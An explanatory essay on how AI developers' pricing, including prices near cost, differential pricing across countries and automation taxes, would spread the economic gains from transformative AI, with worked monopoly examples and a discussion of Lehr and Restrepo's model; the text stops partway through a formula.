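# Sharing the gains from transformative AI through prices and access

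## Prices, profits and who gains from a new technology

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Part of the gain would go to the people and firms who use it, and part to the developer, the company that builds an AI model and sets its price and terms of access. A lower price shifts more of the gain from the developer and its shareholders to users, and gives access to people whom a higher price would have kept out.

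A developer that wants to spread the gain can do so in several ways. It can lower its price for everyone. It can use differential pricing, charging different buyers different prices for the same product, so that poorer buyers pay less. It can make an access commitment, a promise to supply a stated group with a stated service, free or at a stated price. Or it can set prices to maximise profit and share the profits, for instance under the Windfall Clause, a proposed binding promise by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large future profits. Schnidman and Korinek, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, favour lower and differential prices over large profits. Governments can also require developers to share the gain.

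### Why a developer might have market power

Only a developer with market power, the ability to charge more than the cost of supply and still keep customers, has these choices. A wheat farmer who asks ten percent above the going price sells nothing, and so has little choice about what to charge.

The usual reason to expect market power in AI is its cost structure. Training a model is a fixed cost, which does not depend on how much the developer sells. Inference, or running the trained model to produce answers, has a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more answer. A large fixed cost makes entry risky, and Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe how this can protect the first firm to enter. Suppose one firm has already paid to develop a model. A rival considering the same investment knows that the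 incumbent can cut its price to marginal cost as soon as the rival enters. The rival would never recover its investment, so it stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging a monopoly price.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, lists further reasons why AI markets may become concentrated. A few firms control much of the supply of chips and cloud computing. Heavy use of a model yields data that can improve it, and models may come to help build their successors. Companies that already sell popular software can bundle AI with it. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, raises the possibility that once AI matches people across all intellectual work, one company or a small group might dominate the AI market and extend its power across most of the economy. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, share this worry but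 note that if what a model learns in one field proves hard to carry over to another, AI might instead produce separate monopolies in many industries.

So far, the market for language models shows signs of competition. The OECD counted 9 developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and its quality-adjusted price index for their models fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found rapid turnover on OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses buy access to many models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. Open-source models, which any company may host, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same scores on intelligence benchmarks. Yet closed models accounted for well over half of usage for most of the year. A seller that keeps its customers at ten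 times a rival's price has some market power, unless the benchmarks miss a real difference in quality, which Demirer and colleagues think possible.

Competition among developers whose models overtake one another every few months is weak evidence about a market in which one developer has pulled far ahead, which is when profits would be enormous.

### One market at two prices

Suppose demand for an AI service follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. Each buyer wants one unit, and the demand line ranks buyers by the most they would pay. The first would pay almost 100 dollars, the fortieth 60 and the eightieth 20. Each unit costs the firm 20 dollars to supply, however many it sells, so marginal cost is 20. This example leaves out fixed cost for now.

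A monopolist that must charge everyone the same price can sell one more unit only by lowering the price of all the others. Suppose each unit costs 20 dollars to supply. Selling 39 units at 61 dollars brings in 2,379 dollars, and selling 40 at 60 brings in 2,400, so the fortieth unit adds 21 dollars of revenue, more than it costs. Selling 41 at 59 brings in 2,419, only 19 more, so the firm stops at 40. Revenue from Q units is (100 − Q) × Q, so an extra unit adds about 100 − 2Q, which equals the unit cost of 20 when Q = 40.

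At a price of 60 dollars, the firm earns 40 dollars on each of 40 units, or 1,600 dollars in all. Its markup, which is price minus marginal cost as a share of marginal cost, is 200 percent. Buyers also gain 800 dollars in consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. This is the area of a triangle 40 units wide and 40 dollars high.

Another 40 buyers go without. Each would pay at least the 20 dollars it costs to serve them, but none will pay 60. The gains from serving them would form a second triangle of the same size, worth another 800 dollars. Economists call this a deadweight loss, meaning gains that nobody receives because a price above marginal cost deters some buyers.

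If the price falls to 20, the firm sells 80 units and makes no profit. Users gain ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200, made up of the 800 they had before, the 1,600 that was profit and the 800 that was lost at the higher price. If the firm instead keeps its price at 60 and donates its 1,600 profit, it can choose who receives the money, which a price cut does not allow. However, the 40 buyers priced out at 60 still go without the product.

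Someone also has to pay the fixed cost of training. Suppose it is 1,000. The monopolist's best price is still 60, because it owes the 1,000 however much it sells. Its profit after paying for training is 600. At a price of 20, it would lose the whole 1,000. The lowest single price that covers all its costs is about 35.50.

| Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Firm's earnings before fixed cost | Deadweight loss |
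|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 35.50 | 64.5 | 2,080 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the deadweight loss disappears well before the price falls to marginal cost. When demand is linear, the loss shrinks with the square of the gap between price and marginal cost, because the last people to start buying value the service at little more than it costs to provide.

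A serious limitation of all these figures is that they count a dollar the same whoever receives it. Demand depends on what people can pay as well as on what they need, so a clinic in a poor country may get access to AI late, even where it would save lives. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that the benefit of lower prices goes disproportionately to people who already have spending power. They think low-skilled workers who lose from an innovation may do better from targeted public spending funded by high taxes on innovators' profits.

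### Lerner's rule

How far above cost a monopolist goes depends on demand elasticity, the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. Elzinga and Mills (2011), in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, trace the standard measure of monopoly power to a 1934 paper by the economist Abba Lerner. The Lerner index is price minus marginal cost, as a share of price. For a firm that sets the most profitable price,

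(P − MC) / P = 1 / elasticity,

where MC is marginal cost. The rule restates the monopolist's trade-off. To sell one percent more, the firm must cut its price by (1/elasticity) percent on everything it sells, so an extra unit adds only P × (1 − 1/elasticity) to revenue. The firm expands until that sum equals marginal cost, and rearranging gives the rule.

In the example, the firm's margin as a share of price equals one divided by the elasticity. Raising the price one percent from 60 dollars adds 60 cents and reduces the firm's 40 sales by 0.6, or 1.5 percent. The elasticity is therefore 1.5, and 1/1.5 is two thirds. The margin, (60 − 20)/60, is also two thirds. Hall's *Using Empirical Marginal Cost to Measure Market Power in the US Economy* gives the equivalent formula for the ratio of price to marginal cost, elasticity/(elasticity − 1). Here the ratio is 1.5/0.5 = 3, which matches the price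 of 60 dollars and marginal cost of 20 dollars.

Economists before Lerner usually compared a monopolist's price with its average cost, which measures its profit. Elzinga and Mills credit Lerner with shifting attention to the gap between price and marginal cost, where the social loss arises. This distinction matters for AI because a developer with a vast training bill can make no profit and still charge far more than an extra answer costs, turning away people it could have served cheaply. However, Elzinga and Mills regard Lerner's index as a better guide to a firm's discretion over its price than to its ability to sustain monopoly prices.

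Putting measured elasticities into the rule can give misleading results. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11 from daily price differences among companies that host the same open-source model. Under the rule, that implies a price about ten times marginal cost, which seems unlikely where more than 20 hosts may compete to serve one model. The estimate probably captures only short-run responses. Businesses take time to decide whether and how much to use AI, and a seller that wants to keep them as customers for years has reason to charge less than the short-run estimate implies.

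Demirer and colleagues expect demand across the whole market to be less elastic still. If its elasticity is below one, a monopolist would gain from raising the price until demand became more elastic. Developers do not appear to be pricing that way at present. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets a plain price per token (the small unit of text in which companies bill AI use) as consistent with putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit.

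### Two routes from innovation to inequality

A technology as broad as AI changes what people earn as well as what they pay. Korinek and Stiglitz distinguish two ways innovation affects inequality. Innovators earn a surplus, and innovation changes wages and the prices of other inputs, such as capital and land.

The innovator's surplus exists because many people can use a technology at once without using it up, while its owner can exclude others through secrecy or patents and charge for access. Where few can innovate, the surplus exceeds the cost of the innovation, and economists call the excess a rent. Where many equally able innovators compete, the rent they can expect falls to zero, although a few winners may still collect very large sums while most earn little. The monopolist's 1,600 dollars, less its fixed cost, is a gain through this route. Most remedies that involve prices also act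 on this route, including stronger competition policy and shorter patents, which bring prices down sooner but may slow innovation.

To isolate the effect on wages, Korinek and Stiglitz use a model in which output is F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and doubling every input doubles output. Adding one unit of machine labour raises output by the going wage, which goes to the machine's owner. Labour is now more plentiful relative to capital, so wages fall and the return to capital rises. The loss to existing labour, both human and machine, equals the gain to capital.

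The effect on wages depends on whether the other inputs can grow. If capital expands in step with the machines, wages can return to their old level. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, the owners of that input eventually receive the gains and real wages fall. The model is deliberately simple, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI also raises demand for some workers, such as computer scientists.

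A low price for AI does little to make up for lost wages. If a radiologist's pay falls because software reads scans, cheaper software does not restore her income and may lead hospitals to buy more software. She also cannot count on everything else becoming cheap. Korinek finds that hope in a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and objects that relative prices cannot all fall together. Computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper while housing, energy and food become more expensive by comparison.

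Korinek and Stiglitz think the losers from technical progress could in principle be compensated, since the winners gain more dollars than the losers lose. Taxes on unexpected gains to land or existing capital need not discourage production. In practice, a tax authority would struggle to tell old capital from new, and redistribution itself has costs. But a person who has lost her income needs money before lower prices are much use to her, and that money has to come from someone's profits or from taxes.

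### How the question arose

The debate began among people concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, that superintelligence should be developed for the good of all people and guided by widely shared ethical ideals, as recorded in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*. Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argued from fairness that because everyone bears the risk, everyone should share the reward, an argument summarised in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. The Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) asked readers how to spread the benefits globally instead of leaving them with a handful of developers. In a 2019 talk, Cullen O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, presented the Windfall Clause as a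 way to serve Bostrom's principle, and warned that pricing by a few dominant firms would move surplus from consumers to shareholders. Critics replied that sharing profits afterwards comes too late. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues for spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI in advance, and Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* warns that those who control the AI economy may by then be powerful enough to escape meaningful taxation. Schnidman and Korinek returned to the price itself, and to whether a developer that wants to benefit humanity should earn such profits in the first place.

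## The case for pricing AI close to its cost

Schnidman and Korinek ask how a lab that builds a transformative technology can best distribute the gains to benefit humanity at large. Only the abstract of their paper is public, and it gives four findings without the model behind them. A lab creates more social welfare by passing the benefits to users through lower prices than by extracting large profits. It can do further good by charging less where need is greatest, such as in poor countries. It can raise growth and welfare by prioritizing the use of its AI for research and investment over consumption. It must also pay particular attention to safety, which competitive markets would underprovide.

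A single low price would not give research any priority, since a cancer laboratory and a maker of video filters would pay the same. An AI company that wanted to favour research would have to charge the cancer laboratory less or serve it first.

Sam Altman made the popular case for low prices in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title refers to the long period in which computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. He writes that people can afford a good life if they acquire more money or if prices fall, which makes everyone wealthier. Labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so AI that does the work should make most things cheaper. He imagines robots building a house on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials from the site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, which would be cheap because other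 robots had built them.

Korinek's objection that relative prices cannot all fall together applies here, because the owner in this example already has the land. Altman did not rely on prices alone. He expected power to shift from labour to capital, warned that most people would end up worse off unless policy adapted, and proposed taxes on companies and land. At a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he predicted that the cost of intelligence would halve every 18 months to two years. By 2025, in a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he put the fall at about tenfold a year for a given level of AI. Yet Fortune (2026) reported him saying that he did not think anyone knew what to do about the balance between labour and capital.

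Altman was describing a fall in the cost of supplying AI. Buyers receive all of that saving only if the seller cuts its price by as much, and a seller with market power may not.

### A monopolist that values more than profit

*Price of Intelligence*, an IMF working paper by Lehr and Restrepo (2025), gives the most detailed account so far of what such a seller should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. A developer that followed the paper's main advice would earn less, but Lehr and Restrepo also argue against extra taxes on AI, a conclusion developers have reason to like.

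They imagine one firm with a monopoly over an AI that can do a particular kind of human work, such as copywriting or radiology, without help from a worker. Buyers cannot tell the AI's output from a person's, so both sell at the same price. When the firm produces more, that price falls, and the worker's pay falls with it. The firm's profit on each unit is the price minus the cost of running the AI. Investors own the firm, and everyone else lives mainly on wages.

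The firm tries to maximise the sum of three quantities over time:

- its profit;
- the welfare of households, with more weight on poorer ones;
- the wages of households whose pay has fallen, each as a share of what the household earned before.

Lehr and Restrepo offer several reasons why a firm might count wage losses separately. Its managers may think it unfair to push people's pay below what they are used to, or they may fear public anger. Cheaper goods do not offset a pay cut in this separate count, on the view that people notice changes in their wages more than they notice lower prices.

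### How the firm's aims change Lerner's rule

For a firm with these wider aims, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 in Lerner's rule with a term M:

(P − MC) / P = M / elasticity.

A firm that cares only about profit has M = 1. If M is zero, the firm sells at marginal cost. If M is above one, it charges even more than an ordinary monopolist would. In the simplest case, where the price of one kind of work does not affect demand for another,

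M = 1 − μ + μ × G × (n/q) + λ × W × (n/q).

Here n is the amount of work people still supply in the occupation and q is the amount the AI supplies. The firm values an extra dollar for the average household at μ dollars of profit, and λ measures how strongly it wants to avoid wage losses. A person's welfare weight measures how much an extra dollar for them counts compared with a dollar for the average person. G is the amount by which the weights of the workers in the occupation exceed the average. W is larger when those workers earned less to begin with.

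**Efficiency (−μ).** Suppose the price of copywriting falls by one dollar a page. Copywriters lose a dollar on every page they write, the firm loses a dollar on every page its AI writes, and buyers save a dollar on every page. These amounts cancel out, so the net gain comes from the extra pages that buyers now order. Those pages are worth more to buyers than they cost to produce, as long as the price is above marginal cost. A firm with a μ of one counts everyone's dollars equally, so it would cut its price to marginal cost, even after counting copywriters' losses. A firm with a μ of 0.5 would cut it only part of the way.

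**Distribution (μ × G × n/q).** The losses and savings cancel only if a dollar counts the same for everyone. G is positive if the copywriters are poorer than average, so the firm charges more to protect them, and negative if they are richer, so it charges less.

The **wage stability** term (λ × W × n/q) always raises the price. The increase is largest when the AI replaces low-paid workers, because a given dollar loss is a larger share of a small wage.

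Both reasons for protecting workers weaken as the AI's output grows relative to theirs. One percent more AI output lowers wages by a limited percentage, however much AI people already use, while the benefit to buyers grows with the amount they buy. Workers also move to other occupations over time, which reduces n. If the AI makes something that people never made, such as a new protein for medical laboratories, n is zero from the start and only profit and efficiency matter.

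### Markups in 525 occupations

To quantify the rule, Lehr and Restrepo use survey data on 525 US occupations from 2017 to 2021. For each occupation, they suppose that a firm has developed an AI that does the work at half the cost of labour. They set the elasticity of demand for each kind of work at 3, a common value for products that compete with one another. Workers leave an affected occupation at 4 percent a year, so half have left after about 17 years.

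A firm that seeks only profit starts with a markup of about 32 percent, because competition from the people still in the occupation keeps the elasticity of demand for its AI slightly above 4. As those people leave, the elasticity falls towards 3 and the markup rises to 50 percent. A firm that also values efficiency, and would give up one dollar of profit to create two dollars of value for the economy, sets a markup of 15 percent at first and 20 percent in the long run.

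Lehr and Restrepo also consider a firm that pursues every aim in the formula and would give up a dollar of profit to raise the average displaced worker's wages by two dollars. It charges a markup of 33 percent at first on AI that replaces low-paid workers, about as much as the pure profit maximiser, and 15 percent on AI that replaces high-paid workers. A social planner who controls the supply of AI, has no other policy tools and gives profit no special priority would charge 7 percent on AI that replaces low-paid workers and under 1 percent on AI that replaces high-paid workers.

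The table shows the price at each of these markups for work that cost 100 dollars before AI and that AI can do for 50.

| Who sets the price | Markup at first | Price at first | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that values profit only | 32% | $66 | 50% |
| Firm that values profit and efficiency | 15% | $57.50 | 20% |
| Firm with all the aims, low-paid work | 33% | $66.50 | 20% |
| Firm with all the aims, high-paid work | 15% | $57.50 | 20% |
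| Planner, low-paid work | 7% | $53.50 | 0% |
| Planner, high-paid work | under 1% | about $50 | 0% |

The long run here is 100 years, by which time almost everyone has left the occupation. After five years, more than 80 percent of the original workers are still there.

The prices in the table are also what workers earn for the same work. A worker who used to earn 100 dollars gets 66 if the developer charges the monopoly price and 57.50 if it gives weight to efficiency. The monopoly price does protect workers, as Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge, but it is an expensive way to do so. With an elasticity of 3, buyers at the monopoly price use about three and a half times as much of the work as they did before AI, and the AI does most of it. For each extra dollar that a higher price gives workers, buyers pay about 3.50 dollars and the developer keeps the other 2.50.

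For this reason, Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a monopolist helps society most by not exploiting its market power, except possibly in the very short run. Their socially minded firm prices closer to cost than an ordinary monopolist does, but it still charges more than the planner would because it also wants profit.

They also consider an AI that does the work at a fifth of the cost of labour. Markups are slightly higher, and the AI's output is about ten times as large. Concern for workers now has little effect on the price, so they conclude that a socially minded firm with a sufficiently productive AI should weigh only access and profit when it sets prices. That is sound advice about pricing, but it should not reassure workers, because even with a 50 percent markup, the AI would do work that once cost 100 dollars for 30.

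### Cashiers and economists

Concern for the poor barely changes how a firm should price AI that replaces low-paid workers such as cashiers. When Lehr and Restrepo add distribution to the aims of a firm that values efficiency, its markup on AI for the lowest-paid work rises by only 0.1 percentage points, and its markup on AI for the highest-paid work falls by one percentage point.

Low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. Cashiers are in the lowest-paid 5 percent of occupations, but their households range from the very poorest to the 70th percentile of income, and the average is at the 42nd percentile. Many of the poorest households have no earnings, so higher wages for cashiers do not reach them. An extra dollar of pay in low-paid occupations is worth only about one cent more, on distributional grounds, than a dollar spread across the population.

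High earners are a less mixed group. Economics is among the best-paid 5 percent of occupations, and the average economist's household is at the 90th percentile. An extra dollar of pay at this level counts for 12 cents less than an average dollar, which gives the firm a modest reason to sell AI economists cheaply.

The formula also divides these small amounts by about four, because at the price set by a firm that values efficiency, the AI supplies about four times as much work as people did before. For low-paid work, the distribution term is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 4, or about 0.001, while profit and efficiency together contribute 0.5.

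The result also depends on the welfare weights, which Lehr and Restrepo take from a 2016 study by Lockwood and Weinzierl. That study inferred them from how steeply US taxes rise with income. Under these weights, the firm would give up $1 of profit to raise incomes by $1.90 at the bottom, $2 on average or $3 at the top. A dollar for the poorest thus counts only about 5 percent more than a dollar for the average household, which many people would find far too little. If the value of a dollar were inversely proportional to income, as economists often assume, a dollar would count five times as much for a household with a fifth of the average income as for the average household.

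Lehr and Restrepo test what happens when a firm's distributional concerns are ten times stronger. The firm adds one percentage point to its markup on AI for the lowest-paid work and halves its markup for the highest-paid. Even then, a dollar for the poorest counts only about one and a half times as much as an average dollar, so the test is less demanding than it sounds. Multiplying by ten also makes the weight on the richest negative, which means the firm would treat a loss to them as good in itself. A better test would raise the weight on the poor much further without making the weight on the rich negative.

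The point about cashiers still partly holds despite this criticism. Raising cashiers' pay is an indirect way to help the poor, however much weight the poor are given. But a household at the 42nd percentile may fall lower once it loses the cashier's wage, and the weights do not change when it does.

### Holding prices up while workers adjust

The best argument for a higher price is that it would slow the adoption of AI. At the GovAI seminar, William Gale of the Brookings Institution gave the example of driverless cars. If they replaced every Uber and Lyft driver overnight, the disruption would be severe, but if the change took many years, drivers could find other work. According to GovAI's transcript, Altman also said he wanted AI to arrive gradually so that people and institutions had time to adapt.

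Several economists have modeled this intuition. Beraja and Zorzi show that automation can go too fast when displaced workers move slowly to new jobs and cannot borrow to support themselves in the meantime. Lehr and Restrepo, in earlier work, found gains from introducing new technology gradually. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, describes both results and adds another reason for delay: a country can retrain only so many people at once.

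Levy Yeyati compares two paths that eventually automate the same amount of work. AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final adoption on the slower path, and 4.4 years on the faster one. The main scenario sets retraining capacity at 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, which matches peak job losses on the slower path. Job losses on the faster path far exceed that capacity, so displaced workers wait longer to retrain. Those who retrain also enter their new occupations at around the same time, which lowers wages there. Some displaced workers give up and move to disability benefits or early retirement. The share who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent on the slower path to 26 percent on the faster one.

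Each person who joins the queue also delays everyone else. Levy Yeyati estimates that at the busiest point of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs the others 1.29 years of average earnings. Employers do not pay that cost when they adopt AI, so some will adopt too early.

Lehr and Restrepo leave this cost out of their calculations. In their model, workers leave an occupation at a rate of 4 percent a year, no matter how many others are leaving at the same time. They treat wage stability as something a firm may or may not value. But if retraining is a bottleneck, even a firm that cares only about efficiency has a reason to go slowly at first.

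Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much AI raises productivity. In the main scenario, Levy Yeyati finds that the faster path is still better for welfare if AI raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 percent over the whole remaining transition. AI that changed the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution would raise productivity far more, but it would also displace more people, which would raise the threshold. The calculation also gives no extra weight to the workers who lose out. With the most generous retraining capacity considered, the threshold falls to 3.4 percent, which suggests that governments could solve part of the problem by paying for more instructors and training places.

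A high price is a poor way to slow adoption, since most of what buyers pay goes to the developer. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, compare monopoly and competition in a model where people build the AI, work alongside it or compete with it. A monopolist produces less AI, so workers who compete with AI lose less pay, but total output is also lower. If the government redistributes the gains, all workers are better off under competition because there is more to share.

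But the government has to make those transfers. Without them, workers who compete with AI earn more under the monopoly. Jackson and Kanik also assume that taxes on wages do not discourage work and that people change jobs without delay, which Levy Yeyati disputes. Lehr and Restrepo likewise find that the more a tax system redistributes, the less reason a developer has to keep its price high. A developer in a country with a weak safety net therefore has a harder choice than one in a country that already compensates people who lose their jobs.

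### Taxes on automation

A government that wants to slow automation can tax it, and the public then receives the extra money buyers pay. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, explain why this might make sense even alongside an income tax. An income tax treats two people with the same earnings alike, whether or not a machine threatens their jobs. A tax on machines can raise the wages of the people who compete with them, which an income tax cannot do directly.

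Using evidence on how industrial robots have affected US wages, Costinot and Werning calculated that the right tax is small, between 3.78 and 6.42 percent in an April 2022 draft. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports a range of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value for the published version. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best tax may fall as robots spread and inequality grows, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages.

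Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also favour taxing robots at first. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites their finding that the best tax rate falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger people choose occupations with automation in mind. That finding supports a temporary tax, just as the retraining argument supports a temporarily high price.

*The AI Layoff Trap* also makes a different argument for taxation, which the survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits to Falk and Tsoukalas. When a company automates jobs, the displaced workers have less to spend, and other companies lose sales. With ten companies of equal size, each bears only a tenth of the lost demand its automation causes. The proposed tax would charge it for the other nine tenths. Returning the revenue to the companies would give the displaced workers nothing, so the paper favors spending it on them.

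*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) proposes taxing AI only once people in cognitive jobs begin to consider moving to manual ones. At the GovAI seminar, Gale raised a practical problem that all such taxes face. If a robot is any technology that saves labour, the definition includes washing machines and personal computers.

Lehr and Restrepo have a more basic objection to taxing AI. Most models of automation taxes assume that machines sell at cost, in which case a small tax does very little damage. The same tax does more damage if the price is already above cost. In the earlier example of an AI service that costs 20 dollars to supply, raising the price from 20 to 21 dollars loses one buyer, who valued the service at about 20.50, so society loses about 50 cents. Raising the price from 60 to 61 dollars also loses one buyer, but this one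 valued the service at about 60.50, so society loses about 40.50.

A monopolist's markup already discourages automation, and at 32 percent it is far above any tax rate Costinot and Werning calculated. Adding a tax would hurt buyers a great deal while protecting workers only slightly. Lehr and Restrepo say the planner's 7 percent can also be read as a tax. That is the highest rate their calculation supports, and it applies to AI that would otherwise sell at cost.

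### When developers compete

This objection loses its force once several developers compete. Lehr and Restrepo divide the 1 − μ in their formula by the number of identical sellers and leave the terms for distribution and wage stability unchanged. Competition has already brought the price close to cost, so a further cut adds little. The reason to charge more remains, at least while workers are still moving to other jobs.

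A few sellers are enough to reach this point. By the same formula, four developers that care only about profit would begin with a markup of just under 8 percent, close to the 7 percent the planner would choose for AI that replaces low-paid workers. With more sellers, the price would be lower than the planner wants.

The advice to price near cost is therefore meant for a developer that is well ahead of its rivals. In a market with dozens of developers, where other companies can host open models cheaply, a developer with a popular closed model may still have a large markup to give up. If a developer that already sells near cost raised its price alone, customers would switch to a rival, so a tax on every seller would do more for workers.

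### Limits of the calculation

Lehr and Restrepo chose the weights on profit, welfare and wages, and do not claim to know what weights real executives would use. The results are sensitive to these weights. In the long run, a firm that valued a dollar for the average household at 10 cents of profit would charge a markup of 43 percent, while one that valued it at 90 cents would charge about 3 percent. The results also depend on the elasticity, which the paper sets at 3. One study it cites found an elasticity of 2.1 between broad occupations. With that figure, the profit maximiser's long-run markup would be 91 percent instead of 50, and the markup of the firm that values efficiency would be 31 percent instead of 20.

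The paper also assumes quasi-linear utility, under which a household's purchases of the goods AI makes cheaper do not depend on its income. Rich and poor households then save the same number of dollars when prices fall, and these savings drop out of the distributional calculation. If richer households buy more of these goods, as Korinek and Stiglitz's point about spending power implies, Lehr and Restrepo overstate how evenly a price cut spreads the gains. The same assumption treats every dollar a household loses as equally harmful, even if the household needed that dollar for rent.

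The firm in Lehr and Restrepo's model has no training costs to recover. A markup of 15 or 20 percent might not cover the cost of developing the AI, and a developer that cannot cover its costs will not keep prices low for long. Lehr and Restrepo also leave out catastrophic risk and limit their conclusions to narrow or well-aligned AI. If a system could do great harm in the wrong hands, wider access to it would not be a benefit in itself.

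The calculation covers only the United States, although the largest developers sell worldwide. In most other countries people earn less, and many of the workers AI might replace have no unemployment insurance. A price that suits US buyers may be too high for most people in a poor country. A developer can't use welfare weights based on US taxes to decide how much a dollar for a farmer in Kenya should count compared with a dollar for a farmer in California.

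## The case for charging richer and poorer buyers different prices

A developer that has to charge one price everywhere will often choose one that suits its richest customers. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose AI service costs 20 dollars a unit to supply, could also sell it in a poor country where demand follows P = 30 − Q. Nobody there would pay more than 30 dollars, so the developer sells nothing there at its monopoly price of 60. Cutting the price everywhere to just under 30 would bring in the first few customers there, but it would reduce the developer's profit from 1,600 dollars to about 700, so the developer keeps the price at 60.

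If the developer can charge the poor country separately, its best price there is 25 dollars. At that price, the developer sells 5 units, earns an extra 25 dollars and gives buyers 12.50 dollars of consumer surplus. Buyers in the rich country still pay 60, so nobody loses. Varian's survey *Price Discrimination* (1987) describes as robust the result that typically some people gain and nobody is worse off when separate prices open a market that a single price would leave unserved.

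The poor country gains modestly. Another five people, who would pay between 20 and 25 dollars, still go without. A profit-seeking developer also has no reason to serve anyone who cannot pay 20 dollars.

### By person, by version and by group

A seller that priced perfectly by person would charge each buyer the most they would pay. In the rich country, the developer would sell 80 units instead of 40, because it could offer discounts to people who would not pay 60 dollars without cutting the price for anyone else. The deadweight loss would disappear, but the developer would keep all 3,200 dollars of the gain. Sellers seldom know enough about their customers to price this way. Varian (2018), in *Differential pricing and welfare*, adds that a seller can be too good at bargaining, since people will not visit a shop if they expect it to charge them the full amount a purchase is worth to them.

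Pricing by quantity or version means offering everyone the same menu and letting buyers choose. In Varian's example, an airline has 50 business travellers who would pay 500 dollars for a ticket and 50 tourists who would pay 200. With one price, the airline earns most by charging 500 dollars and selling only to the business travellers, which brings in 25,000 dollars. If it also sells a 200-dollar ticket that requires a Saturday night stay, the tourists buy that, the business travellers keep paying 500, and revenue rises to 35,000. This works only if business travellers would pay the extra 300 dollars to avoid the Saturday stay. If they would accept the stay to save 250 dollars, the airline must cut the full fare to 450 or less, or make the cheap ticket worse.

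Sellers have long made their cheap versions worse. Varian quotes the French engineer Dupuit, who observed in 1849 that railways left roofs off third-class carriages, though roofs cost little, to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. A developer with a cheap plan for poor users has the same motive to withhold a feature that would cost it almost nothing to include.

Pricing by group depends on something the seller can observe, such as age, student status or country. This form is the most relevant to poverty, because a country's average income is a rough guide to what its residents can afford, while a menu reveals only what buyers are willing to pay. According to Varian's survey, every form requires market power, a way to sort buyers, and a way to stop those who pay the low price from reselling to those who pay the high one.

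### When separate prices do harm

Differential pricing can reduce the total gain if a single price would have served both markets. If the poor country is replaced with a middle-income one, where demand follows P = 80 − Q, the best single price becomes 55 dollars, and both countries buy at that price.

| | One price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the rich country | 55 | 60 |
| Price in the middle-income country | 55 | 50 |
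| Total units sold | 70 | 70 |
| Consumer surplus, rich country | 1,012.50 | 800 |
| Consumer surplus, middle-income country | 312.50 | 450 |
| Developer's earnings | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| Total gain | 3,775 | 3,750 |

The developer sells 70 units either way, but with separate prices some of them go to buyers who value the service less than others who go without it. For example, a buyer in the middle-income country who values it at 52 dollars gets it, while a buyer in the rich country who values it at 58 dollars does not.

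Varian proves a general version of this point in his survey. Buyers value any extra units at no more than the old single price, or they would already have bought them. With a constant marginal cost, the change in the total gain therefore cannot exceed the change in total output times the difference between the old price and marginal cost. This means the total gain can rise only if total output rises.

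When demand curves are straight lines and a single price would serve both markets, charging different prices never raises total output. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009) study curved demand in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*. Differential pricing does best when a lower price in the poor market attracts many new buyers and a higher price in the rich market drives few away. They find that in many intermediate cases a limited price gap is better than either a single price or complete freedom to discriminate.

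These results count every dollar equally. In the table, buyers in the rich country lose 212.50 dollars, buyers in the middle-income country gain 137.50 and the developer gains 50. If a dollar for the developer counts the same as a dollar for a rich buyer, separate prices are worthwhile once a dollar for a middle-income buyer counts about 1.2 times as much. If the developer's profit does not count at all, a dollar for a middle-income buyer must count about 1.55 times as much. Incomes differ between countries by far more than that, so efficiency is a weak objection to lower prices for poor countries.

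### Prices that favour poorer buyers

A developer that wants to favour poorer buyers can adapt the version of Lerner's rule that Lehr and Restrepo derived. Leaving wages aside, the term M in that rule becomes

M = 1 − μ × w,

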